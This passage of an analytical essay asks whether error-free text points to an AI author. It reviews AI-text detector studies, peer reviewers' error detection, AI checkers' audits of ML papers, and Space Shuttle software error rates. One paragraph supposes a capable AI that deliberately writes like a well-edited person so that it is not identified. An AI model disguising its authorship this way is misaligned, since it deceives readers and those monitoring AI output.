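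The absolute percentages are not very reliable. The detectors produce different kinds of score, so the researchers converted most of them to a scale from 0 to 1 with their own formulas, then counted everything from 0.5 upwards as AI. A detector that flags every document under this rule may have its cut-off in the wrong place. The paper states that the before-and-after comparisons don't depend on the cut-off, but this is true only of the average scores, not of the share of documents counted as AI. A second table for the same period also gives different figures for MAGE, 21.9% before editing and 8.9% after, although both tables show a drop.

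The study also contains no AI-written texts, so a program that called everything human would have matched Binoculars' near-perfect result. The result shows that professional polish need not trigger a detector, but it doesn't show that the same detector, at the same setting, would have caught AI-written text.

With so many documents, even very small shifts are statistically significant. Park and colleagues report that only 7 of the 13 detectors shifted by a practically significant amount. The usual measure is the average shift divided by how much the shifts vary, and 0.2 is the conventional minimum for a small effect. The seven that reach it over the whole period include MAGE (0.31, downwards) and LastDE+ (0.24, upwards). Fast-DetectGPT falls just short at 0.18, but reaches 0.21 on the documents from before 2023.

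One of the three researchers, Gahye Jeong, works for Wordvice, which sells editing and could benefit from a finding that detectors mishandle edited text. Wordvice also lets its editors use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors such as punctuation and subject-verb agreement, though it forbids AI rewriting. The paper describes this policy but does not report checking whether editors followed it. Neither point explains the most informative result, which is that detectors' scores moved in opposite directions on the same documents.

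Editing had less effect on the documents from 2023 to 2025. MAGE's average score fell by 0.031 after editing, compared with 0.130 for earlier documents. Park and colleagues think recent drafts may be more polished when they reach the editor, in some cases presumably because an AI has polished them.

### When an AI does the polishing

If detectors responded only to polish, it shouldn't matter whether a person or an AI did the polishing. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested AI polishing on 300 human texts of six kinds, including speeches and paper abstracts. They asked five language models to improve each text to various degrees, then ran 12 detectors on the results. Unlike Park and colleagues, they chose each detector's cut-off by testing it on known human and AI texts. GLTR, which had flagged 99.9% of the Wordvice drafts, flagged 6.83% of untouched human texts with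 its cut-off set this way. Much of that gap probably comes from the cut-off, though the texts also differ.

GLTR flagged 40.87% of the texts after GPT-4o had made "extremely minor" improvements, and 26.85% when GPT-4o was told to change only 1% of the words. In one example from the paper, GPT-4o added commas, capitalised "Wednesday" and marked film titles for italics, much as a copyeditor would have done. These flags aren't quite false positives, because an AI did alter the text, but a person still wrote nearly all of it.

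The detectors were also poor at telling a little AI involvement from a lot. A large version of RoBERTa flagged 47.69% of texts after minor AI polishing and 51.98% after major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.07% of texts after an AI changed 1% of the words and 9.59% after it changed 75%.

*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect with 400 Arabic articles published in or before 2020. Originality.AI, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged 8% of the untouched articles. It flagged 88% after either of two language models had polished about 10% of the text.

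Published abstracts separate polish from machine origin more clearly. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) collected 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a recent Google model, produce three new versions of each: a rewrite from the abstract alone, a rewrite that also drew on the full article, and a new abstract written from the article. They scored all the versions with two commercial detectors.

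| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2013–2015 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AI rewrite from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| AI rewrite with the article to hand | 80.1% | 45.4% |
| New AI abstract from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |

Neither detector flagged any of the 306 originals, many of which had presumably been revised by an editor as well as by their authors. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. Pangram also consistently scored AI rewrites higher than originals. A randomly chosen rewrite made from the abstract alone scored higher than a randomly chosen original about 98% of the time.

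The prompt for these rewrites asked Gemini to make at least some changes, improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. The high rates therefore don't show how often Pangram would flag text in which an AI had only fixed the commas. Saha and Feizi ran an older test that was closer to this, and Pangram flagged 42.56% of texts after extremely minor polishing by Llama 2, a weak model by current standards.

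These detectors may still respond partly to polish. Pangram flagged 2.1% of original chemistry abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and 26.6% of those in theology. Karr and colleagues don't call these false positives, since some of the authors may have used AI. They also found that long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher scores, but they pooled originals with AI rewrites, so the association may not hold for purely human writing.

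### Human readers and typing errors

People who read a lot of AI text treat small errors as a sign of human writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), such readers explained how they told AI articles from human ones. They mentioned vocabulary most often, in 53.1% of cases. They mentioned grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, usually reasoning that AI text is grammatically perfect and human text often has minor slips.

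Most readers are much worse at recognising AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six earlier experiments in which 4,600 people identified AI-written personal profiles with 50 to 52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Frequent users of language models did far better on non-fiction. The difference suggests that the text contains cues but people need experience to use them.

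Readers without that experience may instead take polish as a sign that a person wrote the text. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) showed people a human text and an AI text side by side. They found the human text more readable only about 30% of the time, but tended to assume that whichever text they found more readable was the human's. This tendency was weaker among people who were told after each answer whether they had been right.

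*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some writers saw a warning that their work would be checked for AI and others did not. Judges then compared essays in pairs, and in 1,999 comparisons they chose the warned writer's essay as the human one 54.13% of the time. The difference is small but unlikely to be chance. The warned writers may have edited their work to sound more human, but the result doesn't show that typing errors contributed to the effect. Neither of these two experiments tested that directly by putting errors into one copy of a text, leaving the other copy clean, and asking who wrote each.

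*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) counted typing errors in referees' reports for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, as a sign of AI use, because language models hardly ever misspell a word. The paper describes the count as indirect and inconclusive evidence, since better spellcheckers would also reduce errors.

An error can also reveal more detail about its author. The Scholarly Kitchen's article on copyediting misspelled Ronald Reagan's name as "Regan". One reader commented that the rest of the piece was so clean that they had wondered whether the spelling was a joke or a reference to somebody else. (Reagan's chief of staff was Donald Regan.) The author replied that he hadn't gone to school in the United States. In a careless text, the misspelling would probably have prompted neither the comment nor the reply.

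### From a detector to a predictor

A detector is only a proxy for what a predictor infers about an author. It classifies a finished text, usually without information about where the text appeared, while a predictor's inference affects what it writes next and can draw on a journal's name or a date. Still, several of these detectors use only a language model's word probabilities, which a predictor computes anyway, so the same information is available to it. Detectors can't settle the empirical question of whether a predictor uses that information as Fast-DetectGPT does, as MAGE does, or in some better way.

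The closest evidence comes from tests of language models as detectors. Almohaimeed and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic assistant, whether an AI or a human wrote each Arabic article. It wrongly attributed 16.49% of the untouched human-written articles to an AI, and 34.97% after another model had polished about 10% of the text. An assistant's answer may differ from what a base model infers about authorship when continuing a document, but the result makes it credible that a language model could mistake lightly polished human writing for AI writing.

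Pangram's results suggest that style can be much stronger evidence of an AI author than the absence of errors. Pangram was at least about 100 times more likely to flag a new AI abstract than an original from 2013 to 2015. These abstracts averaged about 180 words, whereas at the invented error rates it would take roughly 100 error-free pages to shift the odds towards an AI author by the same factor. A predictor that distinguished AI from human text as well as Pangram would infer the author mostly from the wording, and fairly early in the text. A user who asks it for clean text therefore has less reason to worry about the lack of misspellings than about any phrase in the prompt, or in the model's own output, that sounds like an AI.

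That would be good news for professional editing, since the human abstracts were polished and still passed. But detectors pick up the habits of existing AIs, and even those are changing. Saha and Feizi found that detectors flagged 46% of texts polished by Llama 2 and 23% of those polished by the newer DeepSeek-V3. The AI author that Hubinger and colleagues worry about is more capable than either and might deliberately write like a well-edited person. If it did, the wording would not help a predictor identify it, and the predictor would have to rely on the starting odds, the label and the errors.

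## Peer-reviewed research papers

Copyeditors seldom question a paper's claims. That is the job of peer reviewers, researchers in the same field who read the manuscript and advise the journal's editor on whether to publish it. Readers often take publication in a journal as a sign that a paper's methods and reasoning are correct. To test this, researchers have planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers reported. More recently, they have used a language model to search thousands of published papers for mistakes.

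### What reviewers do

*Blinding in Journal Review* quotes a definition of peer review as the evaluation of research for "competence, significance, and originality". Correctness is part of competence, but a reviewer who reports that a paper is correct but unimportant has also reviewed it properly. Peer review began as informal advice to the editor and only later became the measure of a journal's quality.

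According to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, most journals don't tell reviewers what to look for, and most reviewers learn by trial and error. Having to assess many qualities at once may also make them worse at assessing each one. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of this in people and describes a similar pattern in GPT-4, an older language model. GPT-4 struggled to find flaws that researchers had planted in 13 papers when asked for a general review, but did better when asked to look for errors.

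### Errors planted in medical papers

Godlee and colleagues (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, had accepted, and sent the altered paper to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of these weaknesses. The experiment mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who the authors are, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1.

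Reviewers can notice more errors than they list in their reports. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, apparently received the same paper without knowing it was part of an experiment. In a 2015 letter she recalled listing three fatal flaws and telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable. She offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. She thought many other reviewers would have stopped early too.

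A larger trial at the same journal partly answers her objection. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance. They sent the reports out several months apart. *What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) gives the fullest account of what reviewers missed. The 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first report, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%.

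The reviewers noticed biased randomisation more often than any other error. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection found it, but fewer than 40% of the others did, and the others also found fewer errors overall. Greenhalgh's explanation, that reviewers stop once they find a fatal flaw, doesn't fit those who were willing to see the paper published. About a quarter of the reviewers without training did not recommend rejecting the second paper.

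Journals usually consult more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each independently found 29% of the major errors, together they would find 64% and miss about three of the nine. Real reviewers would miss more, because they tend to notice the same errors, as proofreaders do.

Training reviewers had a small effect in the BMJ trial. One group attended a full-day workshop and another studied a package at home. On the next paper, the home-study group found 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for reviewers without training. About six months later, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant. A Cochrane review of ten studies concludes that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors. Lack of time may limit reviewers more than lack of skill. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that the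 untrained reviewers in the BMJ trial spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a paper, which is too little time to rework many calculations.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but many natural errors also get past peer review. The Economist's *Sloppy stats shame science* (2004) describes a study by Emili García-Berthou and Carles Alcaraz, who found at least one statistical error in 38% of the Nature papers they sampled and a quarter of the BMJ papers. Not all of the errors led to wrong conclusions.

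Journals formally correct very few papers. *Obtaining Published Errata to Randomised Controlled Trials* found corrections for 1.2% of trials across all journals and 7.8% in four leading ones. Of the corrected trials, 77% also had a duplicate record in the database that didn't mention the correction. A predictor's training text would therefore mostly contain the errors without the corrections.

### A search of 2,500 published papers

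The medical trials measured what reviewers report, but the residual error rate also depends on how many errors authors initially make. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimated the residual rate directly for machine learning papers. The researchers built a checker from GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, and ran it on 1,600 papers from the ICLR conference, 500 from NeurIPS, also a conference, and 400 from the journal TMLR.

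One instance of GPT-5 searched for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in proofs, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. A second instance rechecked the list and removed items it classed as false alarms. It also marked mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change a result or mislead a typical reader. The instructions excluded grammar, ordinary typos and matters of judgement such as novelty.

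The checker flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of the 2,500 papers (99.2%), with an average of 4.66 per paper. Just over half of the flags concerned mathematics. Many of the mistakes were small. For example, one paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table.

Other errors were serious. A paper from ICLR 2021 claimed to prove that, under certain conditions, a neural network gives any two different graphs different representations. The network updates a number at each node, then pools the numbers from before and after the update into one unordered collection. A human reviewer on Bianchi's team found a counterexample using two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes. In the first graph, the nodes start at 0 and 2, and the update changes them to 1 and 3. In the second, they start at 1 and 3, and the same update changes them to 0 and 2. Both graphs end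 up with the collection {0, 1, 2, 3}, so the theorem is false. In another paper, a single mistake in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

Bianchi and colleagues reviewed by hand all 316 flags the checker raised in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. Some false alarms came from text-recognition software, which had dropped a square root from a correct formula in one paper. Others came from unusual notation. The team picked the 60 papers at random from those with at least one potentially substantive flag, so the share of flags that are genuine mistakes could be different in the rest.

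To measure how many mistakes the checker missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written. The checker found 60% of them. If both percentages hold for the whole collection, the true average is $4.66 \times 0.832 / 0.60$, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper.

### How rare is a paper without mistakes?

Nineteen of the 2,500 papers, or 0.76%, had no flags. If flags fell independently at the same average rate in every paper, the expected share would be $e^{-4.66}$, or 0.95%, which is about 24 papers. The gap between 19 and 24 could easily be chance.

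The close match is surprising, because papers differ in length, how much mathematics they contain and how careful their authors are. If flag rates varied between papers according to the exponential distribution used earlier for misspellings, about 18% of papers, or 440, would have had no flags. The counts also have a narrow spread, since the standard error of 0.04 that Bianchi and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of about 2.0 flags per paper, compared with 2.2 if flags were independent and equally likely in every paper.

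Taken at face value, these figures make it unlikely that a minority of research teams is exceptionally careful. But the checker may tend to flag a few items in any paper, which would make careful and careless papers look more alike than they are. The human check can't rule this out because it excluded papers with no flags or only minor ones.

Because the checker raises false alarms and misses mistakes, the 19 papers without flags may also not be the flawless ones. At the measured rate of about 0.78 false alarms per paper, a flawless paper would have only a 46% chance of getting no flags. A paper with one real mistake and no false alarms would go unflagged 40% of the time. If false alarms are as common in flawless papers as in others, 19 papers without flags imply at most about 41 flawless papers in the collection, or 1.7%. The number would be lower if some of the 19 contain mistakes that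 the checker missed, as is probable.

The next table shows how the answer changes with the rate and kind of mistake. It assumes that mistakes occur independently at a constant rate. The crossover lengths also assume, as in the earlier invented example, that the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of a human author and that the AI makes a tenth as many mistakes as people do.

| Mistakes counted | Average per paper | Papers with none | Crossover length in papers |
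|---|---|---|---|
| Flags, NeurIPS 2021 | 3.8 | 2.2% | 2.0 |
| Flags, all 2,500 papers | 4.66 | 0.95% | 1.6 |
| Flags, NeurIPS 2025 | 5.9 | 0.27% | 1.3 |
| All papers, adjusted for false alarms and missed mistakes | 6.5 | 0.16% | 1.2 |
| Potentially substantive flags only, all papers | 0.32 | 73% | 24 |

On these assumptions, two papers in a row without any objective mistake would point to an AI author at most of the rates in the table. Papers without a substantive mistake are fairly common, so it would take about 24 of them to do the same.

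The figure for substantive mistakes is probably the least secure, though. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the human reviewers marked 86, but they agreed on only 62. GPT-5 may also be worse at finding serious errors than the 60% result suggests. Xi and colleagues used language models to insert 713 errors, each designed to invalidate one of a paper's claims, into papers accepted at another machine-learning conference. GPT-5 was the best of five models at finding them, but its ten best guesses included the right passage only 39.1% of the time.

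### Papers from before ChatGPT

The older papers are the better baseline for a predictor meant to imitate people, because hardly any of their authors could have used a capable language model. The checker flagged an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper for NeurIPS 2021 and 4.1 for ICLR 2018. By 2025 the averages were 5.9 for NeurIPS and 5.2 for ICLR. TMLR is less helpful because Bianchi and colleagues grouped its 2022 and 2023 papers together.

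Part of the increase at NeurIPS might come from longer files, because in 2024 the conference began requiring authors to put appendices in the main document. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the first ten pages of each paper and still found an increase. They suspect that hurried authors and overworked reviewers contributed to it. ICLR received 1,013 submissions in 2018 and 19,619 for 2026. AI-written passages may also have contributed, but the researchers didn't try to identify such passages.

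If a predictor has learned this trend, the date in a prompt affects its predictions. By the NeurIPS averages, a paper from 2021 is about eight times as likely as one from 2025 to have no flags, but roughly 98% of the 2021 papers would still have at least one. An early date is therefore a better explanation for an error-free paper than the journal's name, but still far from a sufficient one.

### How many errors AI reviewers find

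The checker's 60% came from one model at the end of 2025, and newer systems had higher detection rates in benchmarks from 2026. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of his first set, which was too basic, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information that a reader would need. The best system, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial service called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

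Pooling helped a great deal, but the systems missed some of the same errors. If the eleven systems in the results had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500. In fact, they all missed seven out of 100, all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about pre-registration (publishing the plan of a study before running it) and about having reported all its measures, and no system flagged that these were missing.

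He didn't measure false alarms, and GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to catch 71 planted errors. He also used a language model to decide which comments matched planted errors, and checked only some of its decisions himself.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms as well as detection rates. They planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The highest detection rates were 70.6% in astrophysics, for the researchers' own system, and 81.1% in machine learning, for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

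Misrepresented citations were the hardest errors to detect in astrophysics. The researchers' own system, which retrieves and reads the cited papers, found 46.7% of these errors. No other system found more than 26.7%.

On clean copies, most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%, but their flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. If GPT-5 made false mathematical objections that often in Bianchi's study, the true number of mistakes would be well below the estimate. Human reviewers in that study rejected only 17% of flags of all kinds, which suggests that it didn't. But they judged objections that GPT-5 had already explained to them, whereas Zubeldia and colleagues tested mathematical objections with computer algebra, so one of the two methods may have been too lenient or too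 strict.

The best of Litvak's systems has a detection rate of 71%. If human authors ran it on every paper before publication and correctly fixed everything it caught, the average number of mistakes per paper would fall from 6.5 to about 1.9, and 15% of papers would have none. With all the systems pooled, the average would be about 0.45, and 64% of papers would have none. These figures are optimistic, because real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones and corrections can be wrong. Bianchi and colleagues judged only 157 of the checker's 207 suggested fixes to be correct. Even if people wrote every word of such a paper, its correctness would depend partly on an AI.

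### What to expect from a peer-review label

A predictor that has learned what published papers are like should write a paper with several objective mistakes when the prompt labels it as published at ICLR or NeurIPS. The label can still help, because it makes a competent research team more likely as the author and probably excludes some of the worst manuscripts, since most of the BMJ's reviewers recommended rejecting the papers with nine major errors. But the BMJ results give little reason to think that review removes most of the mistakes in the papers it accepts.

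Probably fewer than 2% of peer-reviewed papers have no objective mistakes. When a user asks for one that is error-free, the peer-reviewed label therefore does little to explain why the text is so clean, and an AI author becomes a more plausible explanation than it was. A predictor could also meet the request by choosing an easier subject. Over half of the flagged mistakes were mathematical, so a short paper with few equations has a much better chance of being both error-free and written by a human.

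The label is more compatible with requiring only that a paper contain no mistake that would change its results. If the checker's figure of 73% is roughly right, most published machine learning papers already meet that standard, and a predictor would have little reason to suspect an AI. The user would still have to find the smaller mistakes, and the label would not guarantee that the paper was not among the other 27%.

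## Reviewed software: the Space Shuttle code and open-source projects

Programmers can run the code they review, while reviewers of a research paper usually only read it. A failed run may reveal a mistake that several careful readers missed. The most important software errors are a program's failures to meet its specification.

The strongest example of people removing such errors by procedure is the flight software of the Space Shuttle, the reusable spacecraft that NASA flew from 1981 to 2011. IBM wrote the main program, which controlled the engines, turned the craft in orbit and guided its landing. *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*, by Spector and Gifford, describes IBM's job as supplying "error-free" software (quotation marks in the original). Four computers ran identical copies of the program and constantly compared results. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz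 and Rus, 2004) points out that this arrangement protects against a broken computer much better than against a faulty program, because all four copies are likely to fail in the same way.

### How the team found errors

The shuttle software had about 420,000 lines, and about 275 people supported its development, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). The report explains that testing alone couldn't establish that the software was safe enough, because showing that software fails less than once in ten million hours would take longer than anyone will use it. The team therefore aimed to show that its process reliably produced software of a known quality.

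*They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 2007), a magazine article first published in 1996, reports that about a third of that work came before anyone wrote code. NASA and the contractor agreed in writing on exactly what each change should do. A change that let the Shuttle navigate by GPS satellites involved 6,366 lines of code, and its specification ran to 2,500 pages.

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes how the contractor then divided the work between groups under separate managers. One group checked that the designs matched the requirements, another wrote the code, a third tested it, and a fourth made sure that only approved pieces went into a release. The programmers also held formal inspections, moderated meetings in which colleagues went through the code. Among other things, they checked that connected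 parts of the program used the same units, ranges and starting values.

The job of the testers, or verifiers, was to prove the programmers wrong. They had to treat all changed code as untested, whatever earlier tests had shown. Ogletree (2001) explains in *Space Shuttle GPCF* that they designed their tests from the requirements and had to run every changed segment of code on real flight computers. Fishman describes an open rivalry in which programmers inspected their own code more strictly so that the verifiers would find nothing.

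When someone did find an error, the team followed four steps:

1. Remove the error.
2. Identify its root cause.
3. Correct the weakness in the process that had let it escape earlier detection.
4. Search the rest of the program for similar errors.

A database recorded how each error had entered the program and which checks had missed it. Fishman gives the example of a rounding mistake that stopped the Shuttle's robot arm when its wrist had turned almost a full circle. The team searched for the same calculation elsewhere and found eight cases. Seven were harmless, but the eighth helped point the main antenna and could have cut off communication with the ground.

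The team also used these records to predict how many errors each new version would contain. If the programmers and verifiers found fewer than predicted, they might have missed some, so everyone kept working until the count matched the prediction.

In 1988 NASA brought in a contractor, independent of the companies that wrote the software, to examine the most critical parts. Zelkowitz and Rus studied 777 issues that this contractor had recorded by mid-1999. Of the 164 more serious ones, 80 led to actual or planned changes in the software, and 13 of those 80 could have endangered a mission. The contractor's review cost about 3% of the total budget and found problems that the internal checks had missed.

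Zelkowitz and Rus also credit it with a fall in the most serious errors, those that could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew. Ten such errors had flown, nine of them in software from before 1988. But the comparison can't isolate the outside contractor's effect, because the team also carried out a large set of extra audits after the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Those audits, described in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015), probably account for some of the improvement.

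### Did the programmers make fewer mistakes?

The records suggest that the Shuttle programmers made nearly as many errors as anyone else. Zelkowitz and Rus list 1,025 defects that the developer recorded in nine versions, or about 2.5 per thousand new or changed lines. The developer recorded these only after the code was in a build, a working assembly of the whole program. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the team had found about 80% of its errors before that point. If the 1,025 were the remaining 20%, the programmers had made about 13 errors per thousand lines. Lecture slides from Colorado State University (2025) give 16 per thousand as typical for software when testing begins.

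On this rough estimate, each version started with about 570 errors. According to the council's 1993 assessment, the team found 98% of errors before release, which would leave about 11. Fishman's later figure is 99.9% before delivery to NASA, which would leave fewer than one. Nearly all the difference between good and exceptional software therefore comes from the last two percent of errors, which are presumably the hardest to find.

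### How many errors remained

Fishman reports that the last three versions of the program had one error each, and the last 11 had 17 in total. He is the only source for these counts, but most of his other figures, including 420,000 lines of code and a staff of 260, agree with official ones. He gives the group's yearly budget as $35 million, while the National Academies, the council's parent body, put the whole process of developing and checking the Shuttle's software at about $100 million. The larger sum presumably covers other contractors and NASA's own work. A new version came out about once a year with about 45,000 new or changed lines, so even the smaller budget comes to nearly $800 for each of those lines.

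With one error in every 420,000 lines, the chance that a million lines contain none is

$$e^{-1{,}000{,}000/420{,}000} \approx 9\%.$$

The longer record of 17 errors in 11 versions gives a chance of about 2.5%. Either figure would make the Shuttle team a believable source of error-free programs far longer than most people could write. The Colorado slides list two errors per thousand lines as the figure most often cited for software on release. At that rate, the chance of even 10,000 error-free lines would be about two in a billion.

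However, dividing one error per version by 420,000 lines may understate the error rate, because each version kept most of the previous one's code. Ogletree, who worked for the company that later ran the project, reports fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand *modified* lines over the preceding five years. He also says that a typical version changed 2–3% of the code, or roughly 8,000 to 13,000 lines. At most, that is about one defect per version, which is also Fishman's figure. If both were counting the same thing, the team left one error in about 10,000 changed lines, some 40 times the rate calculated from the whole program.

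The counts also include only errors that somebody had found, so they are lower bounds. Orr, a former member of the team, writes that when Challenger was lost the program still contained over 300 errors that people would discover over the next 25 years. If the program was about as long then as it was later, that is 0.7 errors per thousand lines, and some errors may never have been found. The later versions had been checked far more, so their true rate was probably lower than this.

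NASA also flew with errors it knew about. The council's 1993 assessment reports that 50 waivers applied to the main program on one mission, STS-52. A waiver is a decision to accept a condition, such as a known software error, as a tolerable risk. Any change to the code could introduce a new error, so the team often left minor faults alone until it had to alter that part of the program for another reason. Zelkowitz and Rus found that some proposed changes had been pending for more than nine years, and that about a third of the outside contractor's reports concerned documentation that didn't match the code. If those mismatches count as errors, the Shuttle's software was far from error-free, and Fishman's figure of one error per version can't include everything NASA knew was wrong.

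The table shows how much the answer depends on the error rate. The crossover lengths again assume that the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of a human author and that the AI makes a tenth as many errors.

| Basis for the error rate | Errors per thousand lines | Chance that 10,000 lines have none | Crossover length in lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known error per Shuttle version | 0.0024 | 98% | 3.2 million |
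| Upper limit for modified Shuttle code, about 1996–2001 | 0.1 | 37% | 77,000 |
| Highly tested programs, from the Colorado slides | 0.33 | 4% | 23,000 |
| Shuttle errors still undiscovered in January 1986 | 0.7 | 0.08% | 11,000 |
| Figure most often cited for released software | 2.0 | 0.0000002% | 3,800 |

The second row is probably the best guide to new code from such a team, although it also counts only known errors. The Colorado slides give the same 0.1 for the Shuttle and mention a controversy over it.

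Ogletree's paper gives another reason not to expect more. It mainly describes an addition to the Shuttle's software that was at least twice the size of any other change to that part of the program in 13 years. The code reached the verifiers with more errors than expected, and delivery slipped by two months. The team had become extremely good at making small changes to a program it knew well. A user who asks a predictor for an entirely new program is asking for something harder.

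### Errors that survived the checks

The team had corrected 2,764 errors in the main program before the first flight. About 20 minutes before the scheduled launch on 10 April 1981, the crew and technicians still couldn't start the backup software on the fifth computer, and the Shuttle flew two days later. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) explains that the backup could not have started properly while the main program was already running on the other four computers.

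Some of the most dangerous errors appeared only in rare situations. In September 1981, a crew was using a simulator to practise an emergency landing in Spain when all four main computers froze. Orr traces the freeze to a routine that switched fuel between sets of small engines and needed several passes to finish. The second and third main engines had failed about a second apart, and that timing made the program restart the routine halfway through, jump into unrelated code and enter an endless loop. The software on the first Shuttle flight had contained the same error.

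In March 1986, the team found that the same fuel-switching function could also fail if one kind of emergency turned into another within about a second and a half. The failure would have left the craft's control jets without fuel, and the backup software could not have recovered. The software had flown with this error on 24 missions. Searching for similar errors had evidently not exposed it in more than four years, even though the same function had already frozen the computers once.

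The council's 1993 assessment found a general weakness behind such cases. Inspectors considered abnormal situations only when checking how loops ended and how multi-pass tasks behaved. The second check covers the kind of fault that caused the 1981 freeze. The inspectors seem to have based their questions on errors already found, without checking systematically for many others. A study by Herbert Hecht, quoted by the council, estimated that better handling of rare conditions could have prevented over half of all failures in its sample and over two thirds of the most severe ones.

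Inspections were also poor at catching mistakes in the specification, because they mainly checked whether the code agreed with it. During the Shuttle Endeavour's attempt to meet an Intelsat satellite, a navigation routine failed to reach an answer because it mixed numbers of different precision. The requirements had specified those precisions, so IBM could truthfully say that it had coded the software properly and that the software had passed every test. The outside contractor had earlier found over 3,400 places where the program mixed precisions, but limited resources restricted detailed analysis to safety-critical functions, and this routine wasn't classed as one.

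### Ordinary code review

Most code that programmers call "reviewed" receives far less attention than the Shuttle code. In a typical open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, one or two other programmers look over a change before a maintainer accepts it, and automated tests may also run. These projects rarely have a detailed specification to check the code against, or a separate group whose job is to find errors the first readers missed.

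Heartbleed, a fault in the OpenSSL encryption library, shows that such a review guarantees little. One developer wrote the faulty change and another reviewed it before it entered the code at the end of 2011. The program did not check a stated length against the data it had received, so outsiders could read parts of a server's memory. The fault was in released versions for about two years before researchers reported it in April 2014, although OpenSSL protected a large share of the web and anyone could read the code.

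A project's known error rate therefore depends partly on how hard people have looked for errors. If a more thorough search by people or an AI finds decades-old faults, the known rate rises even though the code hasn't changed. GPT-5's search of published papers similarly lowered the apparent quality of peer-reviewed research. Most open-source projects have had far less searching than the 25 further years of paid work that exposed the Shuttle's 300 errors, so their known faults are probably a smaller share of all their faults.

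### What a predictor would make of "reviewed"

The word "reviewed" can mean anything from a quick look by a colleague to the Shuttle's procedures. A predictor given only this word should mostly predict ordinary code, because ordinary review is much more common. A simple example, in which some of the numbers are invented, shows the consequences.

Suppose a prompt includes the statement that a 10,000-line program has no errors, and the odds were previously 1,000 to 1 in favour of a human author. Ordinary reviewed code has two errors per thousand lines, and the AI makes a tenth as many. If all human code were ordinary, the odds would become about 66,000 to 1 in favour of an AI. Now suppose one human program in 10,000 comes from a team like the Shuttle's, with 0.1 errors per thousand lines. The odds in favour of an AI fall to less than 4 to 1, because such teams write nearly all the error-free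 human programs. If it is also clear from the prompt that such a team wrote the code, the odds are about 2,700 to 1 in favour of a human.

A label that identifies an exceptional institution can thus improve a predictor's output much more than the word "reviewed" can. But the calculation assumes that the predictor has learned what the institution's code is like. The Shuttle's programmers used HAL/S, a language developed for that project, and a model's training data probably contains little of their code and many more articles that call it perfect. The model may therefore have learned much more about the code's reputation than about the code itself. As with the "ARC Technical Report" prompt, a Shuttle label might only make the output look better, adding careful-looking comments around ordinary mistakes. Experiments on whether models copy the quality of surrounding code are relevant to this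 risk.

Even a predictor that had seen all of the Shuttle's code would have to reproduce its hidden errors. The real flight software of January 1986 contained about 300 faults that nobody had yet noticed, so a predicted program with that label should contain about as many. A model may have learned about such faults from later corrections, or from how often old code turns out to be wrong.

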